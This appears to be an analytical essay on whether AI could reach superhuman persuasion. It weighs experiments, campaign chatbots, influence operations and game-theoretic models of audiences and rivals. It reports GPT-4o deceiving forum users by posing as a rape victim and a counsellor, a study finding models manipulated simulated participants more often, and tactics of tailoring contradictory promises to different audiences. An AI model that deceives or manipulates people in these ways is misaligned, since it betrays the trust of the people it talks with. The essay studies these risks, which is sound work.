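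A persuader doesn't need every method to get most of the benefit, so a large *G* would be less of a burden than it first appears. Suppose every method moves people by 8 points on average, but its effect varies between listeners with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other methods' effects. A persuader who picks the most effective method for each listener would achieve the following.

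| Methods available | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 13.0 |

The first eight methods provide more than half of what a hundred would. In the experiment with video ads, likewise, one characteristic was enough to get all the benefit the researchers could find. A system could therefore gain a lot from a modest collection of methods. The last few dozen would add little on average, although they might matter very much for the few listeners who respond to nothing else.

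The difficulty of recognising which method to use is harder to overcome. In the same example, a persuader with eight methods gains 2.8 points if it always picks correctly. If its predictions of what will work on each person correlate only 0.15 with the truth, the gain falls to 0.15 × 2.8, or about 0.43 points, which happens to be what personalisation added in the *Levers* experiments. So the small gains measured so far could mean that people differ little in what persuades them, or that they differ a lot and current models are bad at predicting what will persuade each person.

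## Whether a system could learn every persuasion skill

The aggregation argument includes the claim that one system could acquire every persuasion skill, but no explanation of how. A system could practise on each kind of listener and issue and learn from the results. It could practise on only a few, if the skill carried over to the rest. It could also work out what to say from general knowledge of people, as a novelist might write a convincing sermon without ever having preached. Each of these methods works for some skills, but a system couldn't easily learn to found a religion by any of them.

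### Practice on real listeners

A system can learn chess by playing itself millions of times, because the rules determine who won, but to learn persuasion it needs listeners and someone to check whether their minds changed. Training on real people's reactions made models more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments, so the method works where such data exist. But the data are expensive to collect, because people's answers vary for many reasons and detecting a small improvement takes many of them.

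Suppose that listeners' changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version of a persuader is a single point better than another, researchers need about

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300*

conversations with each version. At 14 minutes each, that makes nearly 3,000 hours of conversation for one comparison in one audience–issue pair. The *Levers* experiments had almost 77,000 participants, enough for about six such comparisons. Reinforcement learning doesn't test finished versions against each other like this, but the same noise slows it down.

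Opinions measured right after the conversation may also be the wrong thing to train on. In the contest with the debaters, most of AI's effect had disappeared after ten months, so a system that learns from immediate ratings may get better at producing changes that don't last. Waiting ten months for each round of results would allow only twelve rounds in a decade.

AI companies can get cheaper feedback from the conversations people already have with chatbots. Someone who asks about rent control may end by writing that they have changed their mind, and a company could randomly assign users to different models and count how often this happens with each. But some people will say they have changed their mind just to end the conversation. The feedback is also most plentiful on topics where people are already open to persuasion, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot to talk them out of their religion.

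### Practice on simulated listeners

Simulated listeners are fast and cheap, and they don't get tired. Political campaigns already use them. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican consultants test advertisements on Aaru, a platform that imitates pools of voters with AI agents, and users say it represents an area's voters well. That is customers' opinion, and a simulation can get the mix of voters right without reacting to an argument as those voters would.

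Cheng and You tested whether what a persuader learns from one simulated listener works on others. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning to persuade a Llama model, then tried it on two models it had never met. The table shows how far the listener moved, on a seven-point scale, after three rounds of messages. (The figures come from one of the two training methods they tried.)

| Model playing the listener | Before training | After training | Gain |
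|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The training helped with all three listeners, so the persuader had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of Llama. But replacing Llama with Mistral raised the untrained persuader's score by 1.13, more than six times what training added against Llama. Testing only on Mistral would have made the untrained model look highly persuasive. All three listeners are also language models trained on similar text, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

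Cheng and You checked whether the simulation was plausible by asking 45 people to read 149 transcripts of conversations between models. The readers mostly found that the listener's opinion changed in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. This reasonably tests whether the simulated listener is coherent, but a coherent listener can be much easier or harder to persuade than a real person.

*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, October 2026) introduces a benchmark meant to make simulated people more realistic. It has 1,000 characters with detailed histories, five for each of 200 topics. The histories matter because two people can hold the same view for different reasons. In one of the paper's examples, two people find camping exhausting, one because a tent once leaked and the other because she had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking, so a better tent would address only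 the first complaint.

Zhuang and colleagues kept the persuader the same and changed the model that played the listener. That model also judged whether the persuasion had worked, so a low score could mean that it was hard to persuade or that it judged strictly. The "direct" persuader wrote a message from the context, while the "strategic" one, adapted from Cheng and You's work, repeatedly estimated the listener's position and adjusted its arguments.

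| Model playing listener and judge | Direct | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 49% |

On three older benchmarks, the strategic persuader succeeded between 81% and 100% of the time. A developer who relied on those would have concluded that there was almost nothing left to learn. None of the listeners in these tests were human, so nobody knows whether 10%, 49% or 100% is closest to the persuader's success rate with people.

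The strategic persuader did better than the direct one with all three models, however, and for training this matters more than the absolute scores. A system can learn from a listener that is far too gullible, provided the listener responds best to the same things as real people. How much it learns depends on how closely simulated reactions match real ones. Suppose the true effects of possible messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and simulated reactions correlate 0.3 with real ones. Choosing the best of 1,000 messages by simulation gains about 1.9 points with real people, and choosing the best of a million gains 2.9. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 gains 3.9 with only 1,000 messages, so better simulated listeners help more than a thousandfold increase in practice. Improving them requires data from real people, which simulation was supposed to avoid the expense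 of collecting.

A persuader can also behave differently with real people than with simulated ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that a model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. They think the two kinds of participant probably behaved differently in conversation.

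### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Some persuasion skills can be practiced only a few times, regardless of budget. Founding a movement takes years and usually fails. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a system would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Talking a particular president out of a particular war allows only one trial, because a failed attempt changes what the president will listen to next time.

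Parts of some persuasion tasks, such as founding a religious movement, can be practised separately. A would-be founder can try out thousands of opening lines on strangers, and a system could do the same. But few founders get to practise keeping followers together after a prophecy has failed. Even a persuader who is good at each part may combine them badly.

Human founders also lack practice, since few people who led a great movement had led one before. They may have been talented, or just the lucky ones among thousands who tried. We also identify the person best suited to a movement only after seeing the results. To match that person without practice, a system would have to know in advance what people learned only after many had tried, most of whom are now forgotten.

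Many copies of a system could try to build movements at once, which no human can do. But they would compete for the same followers, and failed attempts might warn the public about the others. This limits attempts to build movements more than attempts to solicit donations, since one failed request for a pound doesn't alert the public.

### Transfer from one subject to another

A system would not need practice in most pairs if skill in a few carried over to the others. Google DeepMind's March 2026 study is the broadest test of whether persuasion in one area predicts persuasion in another. In it, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health.

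In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one fund. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a strong sleep aid that might leave them groggy and a milder one that worked slowly. The researchers recorded whether people's existing views grew stronger, whether opponents switched sides, whether people agreed to a further step such as seeing an adviser, and whether they gave up or staked part of their bonus.

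The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance it strengthened people's views, changed minds and got people to stake money. In health it had no detectable effect on either kind of action, and one version strengthened people's views less often than the control materials did. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that the AI's performance in any one of the three areas did not strongly predict its performance in the others.

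Akbulut and colleagues also warned that the comparison between areas was uneven. People in the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the results measure how much better the AI did than the cards. The cards were unusually effective in the health task, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. If the AI persuaded 40% of people in both finance and health, while the cards persuaded 20% in finance and 38% in health, the AI's advantage would be 20 percentage points in finance but only 2 in health, even though it did equally well in both. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it duller.

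Even with perfectly matched controls, different results in different areas wouldn't show that skill fails to transfer. One model might move people by 10 points in finance, 6 in policy and 2 in health, and a better one by 15, 9 and 3. The improvement carried over completely, since every result rose by half, but the areas still differ in the same proportions. There may be a lower limit on how far any model can move people on health. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train a model in one area and test it in the others, or compare many models across all three, whereas Google DeepMind tested one model.

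India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. These tests pooled the different versions of the experiment and compared how often people changed their views or acted, but they didn't compare the AI's lead over the cards. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy tasks, although their views strengthened less often, and they might have been just as generous without talking to an AI. The study therefore shows that audiences differ, but not how much a persuader would have to learn for each new one.

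Other evidence suggests a fair amount of transfer, at least within text conversations about policy. The models that beat the debaters were ahead on all ten stances. But a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies comparing AI and human persuaders, cited by Tadepalli, found that results varied widely, partly because of the topic. Nobody has tested whether a model that learns to win policy debates also gets better at calming a hostage-taker.

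### Working out what to say

General-purpose models beat the debaters by following instructions, so practice in a particular pair is evidently not always necessary. Linch mentions a harder audience, people who believe conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in these theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The experiment did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had achieved much less.

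In both cases the skill was explaining evidence in writing, which chatbots do routinely. General knowledge from text helps a system learn skills that people describe in writing more than skills they learn by going door to door. The best fundraisers, for example, may know when to stop talking, but few have written down how they know.

Another obstacle is mathematical. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) imagines a persuader who has a list of facts and knows exactly how the listener would react to any combination of them. The persuader has to find a selection that raises the listener's belief in some claim above a threshold. With 40 facts, there are over a trillion possible selections. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that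 no such method exists.

The problem is hard because each fact can change what the others mean. Suppose that every fact answers some of the listener's objections but also slightly weakens the case for the claim. The persuader must answer all the objections using only a few facts. This is a disguised form of "set cover", a classic NP-complete puzzle in which a limited number of sets must between them contain every item on a list. (Wojtowicz's published proof uses a different puzzle and has a slip in it: it assumes that if no item belongs to all the chosen sets, then no two of them overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample. The theorem is still true, because the version with set cover proves it.)

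The theorem is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. If each fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, the persuader only has to report the high measurements. Real persuaders can also settle for a nearly optimal selection. For set cover, repeatedly choosing the fact that answers the most remaining objections often works well.

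The theorem also doesn't limit how persuasive a message can be, since it concerns only the effort of finding one. Human persuaders face the same difficulty with slower brains, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to do worse. It does suggest that extra computing power helps less than one might think in the hardest cases, because a thousand times as much lets an exhaustive search handle only about ten more facts.

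Part of the result supports the aggregation argument, because a system can copy in seconds a message that took years to find, and so could collect the successful messages that many humans have found. But Wojtowicz assumes that the persuader already knows how the listener will react, while real persuaders have to learn this from feedback.

### Campaign chatbots in 2026

In the 2026 American elections, many campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, decided to use them although he was "personally pretty against AI", as he told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Few of the voters who received such messages answered.

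Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). According to Tadepalli, another campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

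NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes a partner at a third firm, Vector Political, who gave a reply rate of 5–10%. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if each voter received several texts. If each received five, the firm would have texted 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be a 5% reply rate.

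The effect on an election depends on three things:

*votes changed = voters contacted × share who reply × share of those who change their vote*

If one in twenty of the Wisconsin voters who replied had changed their vote, the assistant would have won about 500 votes. A persuader twice as good in conversation would have won about 1,000, and one that got ten times as many replies would have won 5,000. Neither improvement would have changed the result, because the liberal candidate won easily. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than one would expect from the price of running a chatbot.

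However, low reply rates are poor evidence about AI's ability to win attention. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases and the AI takes over when somebody answers, so most of these systems played no part in getting the voter's attention. None of the reports gives the reply rate for similar texts where human volunteers handle the replies, so the AI may have done no worse than people.

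Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion, because advertisements made with AI are not necessarily more persuasive, and a four-point polling error could have hidden a one-point effect on voters.

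The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside an organised study comes from a covert experiment on Reddit that its researchers abandoned after a public outcry. They had GPT-4o post in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that it changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. It also lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. The people it argued with had asked to hear arguments, so it didn't have to win their attention.

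### Influence operations

Secret propaganda campaigns are another test of AI persuasion, with fewer ethical constraints. OpenAI bans accounts that use its models for such campaigns and rates the campaigns' spread on the six-category Breakout Scale. None of the five operations in its first report, in 2024, scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

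Two years later the results were often no better. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that posed as Americans to criticise the building of data centres. Another operation linked to China spread false claims that ChatGPT's user data had leaked. OpenAI gave it the lowest rating, Category One, and found that most of its posts got little or no visible response.

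In October, though, OpenAI reported an operation that had spread much further. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian group that ran a research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that invented journalists. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

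The Russian group owed little of this to AI's skill with words. It used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see the group using it to produce campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians. The group therefore benefited from the credibility of honest people. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, so even a high rating doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

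### Attention and trust

Tadepalli and Simon both think the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen, which experiments leave out. Campaign chatbots may have failed because nobody had yet taught them to win attention and trust, or because even a skilled stranger can win very little of either by text. The first explanation is compatible with the aggregation argument, since the system would have one more skill to learn. The second supports the ceiling reply.

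The low ceiling looks more likely for attention, at least in unsolicited texts. Winning a reply is among the easiest persuasion skills to practise, because every message brings a clear result, usually within hours, and campaigns send millions. Human texters have had that feedback since at least 2020, so if a third of strangers could be persuaded to answer, somebody would probably have found out how. The ceiling may also be falling. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts used to work until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland said she got up to five a day and found them extremely annoying. A cleverer opening line might work until every campaign copied it.

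The evidence is not conclusive, because AI has written few of the opening messages so far. A campaign could settle much of the question by randomly assigning voters to receive an opening message from an AI, an expert human, or someone they know. If the AI and the expert each got replies from 1% of voters and the friend got replies from 40%, better wording would not make up the difference.

People do win a great deal of trust, so the ceiling on this skill can't be low in general. But friends, doctors and priests earn trust over months or years, partly by keeping promises and turning up when they are needed. Feedback is therefore slow, and a betrayal may come to light long after the conversation that caused it. From ten-minute conversations, a system can learn to sound trustworthy enough to swindle someone, but it can't learn to earn the kind of trust people place in a family doctor.

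An assistant that people consult about their money or health already has their attention and may have earned some trust, so it is in a much better position to persuade them than a campaign chatbot. But in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, even an assistant that people were already using barely changed their views.

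## Whether success with separate audiences adds up

The ceilings so far apply to one audience at a time. Suppose a system has learned every persuasion skill and reaches the ceiling with each audience separately. It could still fail at a project that depends on several audiences, because they may compare what they heard, or a rival may argue the other side.

### Incompatible promises

A candidate for mayor wants votes from homeowners, who want the city to stop new building, and from an equal number of renters, who want it to build more. The figures below are invented and show the change in the candidate's support, in percentage points.

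| What the candidate does | Homeowners | Renters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises each group what it wants, in private | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Does the same, but the promises leak | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Sides with the homeowners in public | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| Stays vague with everyone | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Ten points is the ceiling with each group, and in private the candidate can reach both. In public that is impossible, because the promise that wins one group loses the other. If *ℓ* is the chance that the private promises leak, then

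*average change = 10(1 − ℓ) − 15ℓ = 10 − 25ℓ*

so the private promises beat vagueness only if *ℓ* is below 28%.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of conversations. If each conversation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the risk is about 5% for a candidate who visits 50 households and passes 28% after 328 conversations. A system that talks to 10,000 voters is almost certain to be caught. A chatbot also leaves every voter with a transcript, whereas a candidate can deny what they said on a doorstep. But voters who expect politicians to tell different people different things may hardly punish it. If a leak only cancelled the gains, the candidate could accept a risk of up to 70%.

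One forum commenter has suggested a way around the problem. A politician could spend 15 minutes with you in private, volunteering opinions you already hold, and later make a vague public statement. You would probably interpret it in light of the conversation and assume the politician meant what you want. The commenter thought an AI could be superhuman simply by doing this with everybody.

This works well if the politician only changes the emphasis. Talking about parks to homeowners and bus fares to renters is harmless, even if every transcript becomes public, if the politician really favours both. When the two groups want opposite things, the private conversations contradict each other as much as explicit promises would, and the vague statement only delays the groups finding out.

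Vagueness can also work without private conversations. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. Suppose each will stay if she thinks her chance of promotion is at least 40%. If the boss says nothing, each puts her chance at 50% and both stay, but if he announces his choice, the loser leaves. Silence works because both employees are already inclined to stay. It would fail with an employee who needs 60%, whom he would have to persuade.

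### Whether listeners should believe private promises

The mayor example assumes that voters believe what they hear in private. Farrell and Gibbons ask when anyone should believe "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make, can't be checked and don't bind the speaker. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true, and the listeners know what the speaker stands to gain. They can believe a claim only if the speaker would have no reason to make it if it were false.

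Suppose a politician is secretly either a liberal or a conservative. The invented figures below show what each kind gains by being honest instead of posing as the other.

| | Speaking to liberals | Speaking to conservatives | Speaking to both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real liberal | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Real conservative | −1 | 3 | 2 |

At a private meeting with liberals, a conservative politician gains by claiming to be liberal, so the audience learns nothing from that claim. The same is true of a liberal who meets privately with conservatives. In public, a politician who lies gains 1 with one audience but loses 3 with the other. Both kinds of politician then do best by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

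Speaking in public can also destroy credibility, which they call "subversion". Someone writing a letter of recommendation may be honest with an employer, but less so if the candidate will read the letter. If honesty gains the writer 1 point with the employer but loses 2 with the candidate, the writer won't be fully honest, and the employer should stop relying on the letter.

In this model, a speaker with good reason to be honest with each audience in private also has good reason to be honest in public, because the gains from honesty with each audience add together. This result depends on there being only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three and found cases in which private talk is credible but public talk isn't. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had people play a game of this kind in a laboratory and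 found clear evidence that adding a second listener changed how the speaker and the first listener communicated.

This is a problem for the aggregation argument. A preacher is credible to her congregation partly because they would leave if she preached atheism across town. A system that tailors its speech to each audience has no congregation to lose, so a listener who knows about the other speeches should discount the one she hears. To be as credible as the preacher, the system might need a public reputation for telling everyone the same thing, and then it couldn't use some of its other skills. But real listeners are more trusting than those in the model, and many wouldn't know about the other speeches.

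### Separate evidence for each listener

A persuader who has evidence as well as promises can sometimes achieve more by giving each listener a different part of the evidence. Suppose two judges hear separate claims against the same defendant, and both start 30% sure of guilt. The quick judge convicts at 50% and the cautious judge at 90%, so the bound *p/t* limits the chance of conviction to 60% with the quick judge and 33% with the cautious one.

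If the prosecutor can report to each judge privately, the prosecutor can reach both ceilings. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both judges get incriminating reports on all of them. The quick judge also gets incriminating reports on 30 innocent defendants, and the cautious judge on three or four of those 30. Together they convict about 93 times. If both judges must see the same reports, the most the prosecutor can get is about 67 convictions, by making incriminating reports that are right 90% of the time. These convince both judges, but the prosecutor can issue them on only about 33 defendants. Incriminating reports that are right half the time would convince only the quick judge and produce 60 convictions.

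In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) worked out the best private messages for groups of any size, for several kinds of goal, and showed when a public message works just as well. In the example, a public message would work just as well if both judges convicted at 50%.

The extra convictions depend on the judges not sharing their reports. The cautious judge gets a clearing report only when the defendant is innocent. If she shows it to the quick judge, he acquits too, and the total falls from 93 to 67. If he shows her his report, the total doesn't change, because she was already going to acquit every defendant it clears.

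Leaks can be much more damaging than this. In an example from *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024), a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of them extremely sceptical. When the product is bad, the seller makes an average profit of about 0.9, on a scale where each sale brings in 1 before costs. If the sceptic shows her advertisement to the others, the profit falls to about 0.002. The seller can guard against this by sometimes discouraging people from buying a good product, so that a discouraging advertisement no longer proves that the product is bad. This keeps the profit at about 0.22 whichever buyer leaks.

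For some goals, each additional leaked message that a listener might see halves what the persuader can be sure of keeping. With 1,000 listeners, about ten leaks can remove the whole advantage of privacy. If the leak comes from a randomly chosen buyer, Haghtalab and colleagues find that the seller can keep about two-thirds of the original profit by giving up on the sceptic. A persuader may therefore do better if it doesn't try to win over the hardest listener, even when it knows how.

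People often tell each other what a persuader has told them. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) recommends the model with a single shared message when listeners may pass on what they heard, and says this "frequently happens in practice".

### Rivals with the same abilities

The prosecutor reached 60% with the quick judge because nobody else was investigating. Suppose a defence lawyer can order investigations too. Of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor's report leaves the judge exactly 50% sure about 60, half of them innocent. The defence lawyer then orders an investigation that establishes which of those 60 are guilty, and the judge convicts only those 30. Competition has lowered the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve from 60% to 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can still get every guilty defendant convicted, but the share of innocent defendants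 who can be convicted has fallen from 43% to zero.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that this is the typical result when persuaders want opposite things. Either persuader can always reveal the whole truth, so neither can end up worse off than if the truth were known. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can end up better off. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that more competition tends to reveal more information. But Ravindran and Cui warn that competition can reduce the information revealed if the persuaders have very few kinds of investigation to choose from.

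A weaker rival can still make a difference. If the defence lawyer can check only half of the doubtful cases, the prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60% to 45%. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), which shares its title with another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's papers, tested competition in a laboratory. Adding a second persuader brought out more information and left the listener better off, but it did not bring out the full truth, as the theory predicts it should.

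Experiments with equally capable AI systems on both sides have had similar results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions one copy of GPT-4o argued for an answer chosen at random, and in others two copies argued for opposite answers. The ranges in the table reflect how confident people were at the start.

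| | One AI, arguing for a change of mind | Two AIs, arguing opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| People who were right and became wrong | 51% | 12–20% |
| People who were wrong and became right | 75% | 33–62% |

An equal rival prevented most of the harmful changes of mind and also prevented some of the useful ones. In the theory, opposition doesn't make true claims less persuasive, but real people who hear two fluent arguments may keep the opinion they started with.

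Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking with a single AI advocate made no clear difference. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Conferring helped less when the judges were AI models. In groups of similar models, minorities with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than minorities with the wrong one.

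A rival can also attack the persuader instead of the argument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about their economic misconceptions. Some first read a short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT's persuasive effect on them was 28% smaller, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. They stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. That is a large reduction from a few sentences, though nearly three-quarters of the effect remained.

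Small differences in quality may matter more when persuaders compete. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed political arguments along a chain. Strong arguments outlasted weak ones mainly when both were in the same message, and the paper compares this with a similar pattern that Chong and Druckman found in people in 2007. So a slightly better persuader could gain more from its advantage when it faces a rival than when it speaks alone, even if the rival reduces the total effect.

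It is unclear whether rivals will have equal AI. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expected that if AI made everyone equally persuasive, more people would compete for influence and nobody would have much of it. Another replied that the few who own the most expensive machines might keep the advantage. Even equal rivals protect only the listeners they reach, and they have as much trouble winning attention as anyone else. They may also reach those listeners late. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two elites who take turns in power and can each reshape public opinion, so one side's success lasts only until the other's turn.

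### Needing everyone and needing anyone

A railway company may need all five landowners along a route to sell, while an inventor may need only one of five investors. If *c* is the chance of persuading each person, and the outcomes are independent, then

*chance of persuading all n people = cⁿ*

*chance of persuading at least one = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

If the chance of persuading each of five people has a ceiling of 0.6, a perfect persuader persuades all five about 8% of the time and at least one about 99% of the time. The table also covers a weaker persuader, a higher ceiling and a majority vote.

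| Chance with each person | All five | At least three | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 68% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose that the best human has a chance of 0.3 with each person and an AI reaches the ceiling of 0.6. The AI is then 32 times as likely as the human to persuade all five, but it still usually fails. It is only about 1.2 times as likely to persuade at least one. So where any one person will do, low ceilings offer little protection, but superhuman skill isn't what makes the project succeed, because the human would probably have managed it too. (If the chance with each person were tiny, doubling it would nearly double the chance of persuading at least one.)

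In a vote, whether the ceiling is above or below one half matters a great deal. In an assembly of 101 members, a persuader with a 0.6 chance of winning over each member gets a majority about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% for a persuader with a 0.4 chance.

These calculations assume that each person's answer is independent of the others', which is rarely true. The next table keeps the chance of persuading each of the five people at 0.6, or at 0.6 until someone raises the alarm, and changes how the outcomes are connected.

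| How the outcomes are connected | All five | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 99% |
| The persuader asks one person at a time, and half of all refusals lead to a warning that stops the rest from agreeing | 8% | 75% |
| A scandal has a one-in-four chance of ruining every attempt, and otherwise each succeeds 80% of the time | 25% | 75% |
| All five always decide alike | 60% | 60% |

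Connections like these make it harder to find one person who will agree, and some make it easier to persuade everyone. With the warnings or the scandal, the chance of persuading at least one person never rises above 75%, no matter how many people the persuader approaches. The friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* who argued that people adapt and push back was in effect denying that people's responses are independent.

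A persuader can sometimes choose how the outcomes are connected. Arieli and Babichenko show that when each additional success is worth more than the last, the best private messages make the successes coincide as much as possible. Suppose five judges each start out 30% sure that a defendant is guilty and convict if they become at least 50% sure. If they all see the same report, all five convict 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their decisions were independent. If the prosecutor needs only one conviction, private reports can incriminate each innocent defendant to two or three of the five judges, so that at least one judge always convicts. That scheme fails if the judges compare reports. Sharing a report helps only when everyone has the same doubt. If five landowners refuse to sell for unrelated reasons, their decisions are much closer to independent.

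*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes two plans, backing many people and winning over a few well-chosen ones. Both need only some successes, but the second allows far fewer attempts. If the chance with each person is 5%, trying 40 people independently gives an 87% chance of at least one success, while trying three gives only 14%. Choosing well can make up for fewer attempts only if the people who matter most are also unusually easy to persuade. The post argues that the heads of AI companies are easy to persuade because they already expect AI to turn out well, but it doesn't test this. Someone who agrees may also need a board, colleagues or regulators to go along. If four other people each have an independent 60% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all five is only 13%, even if the first is certain to agree.
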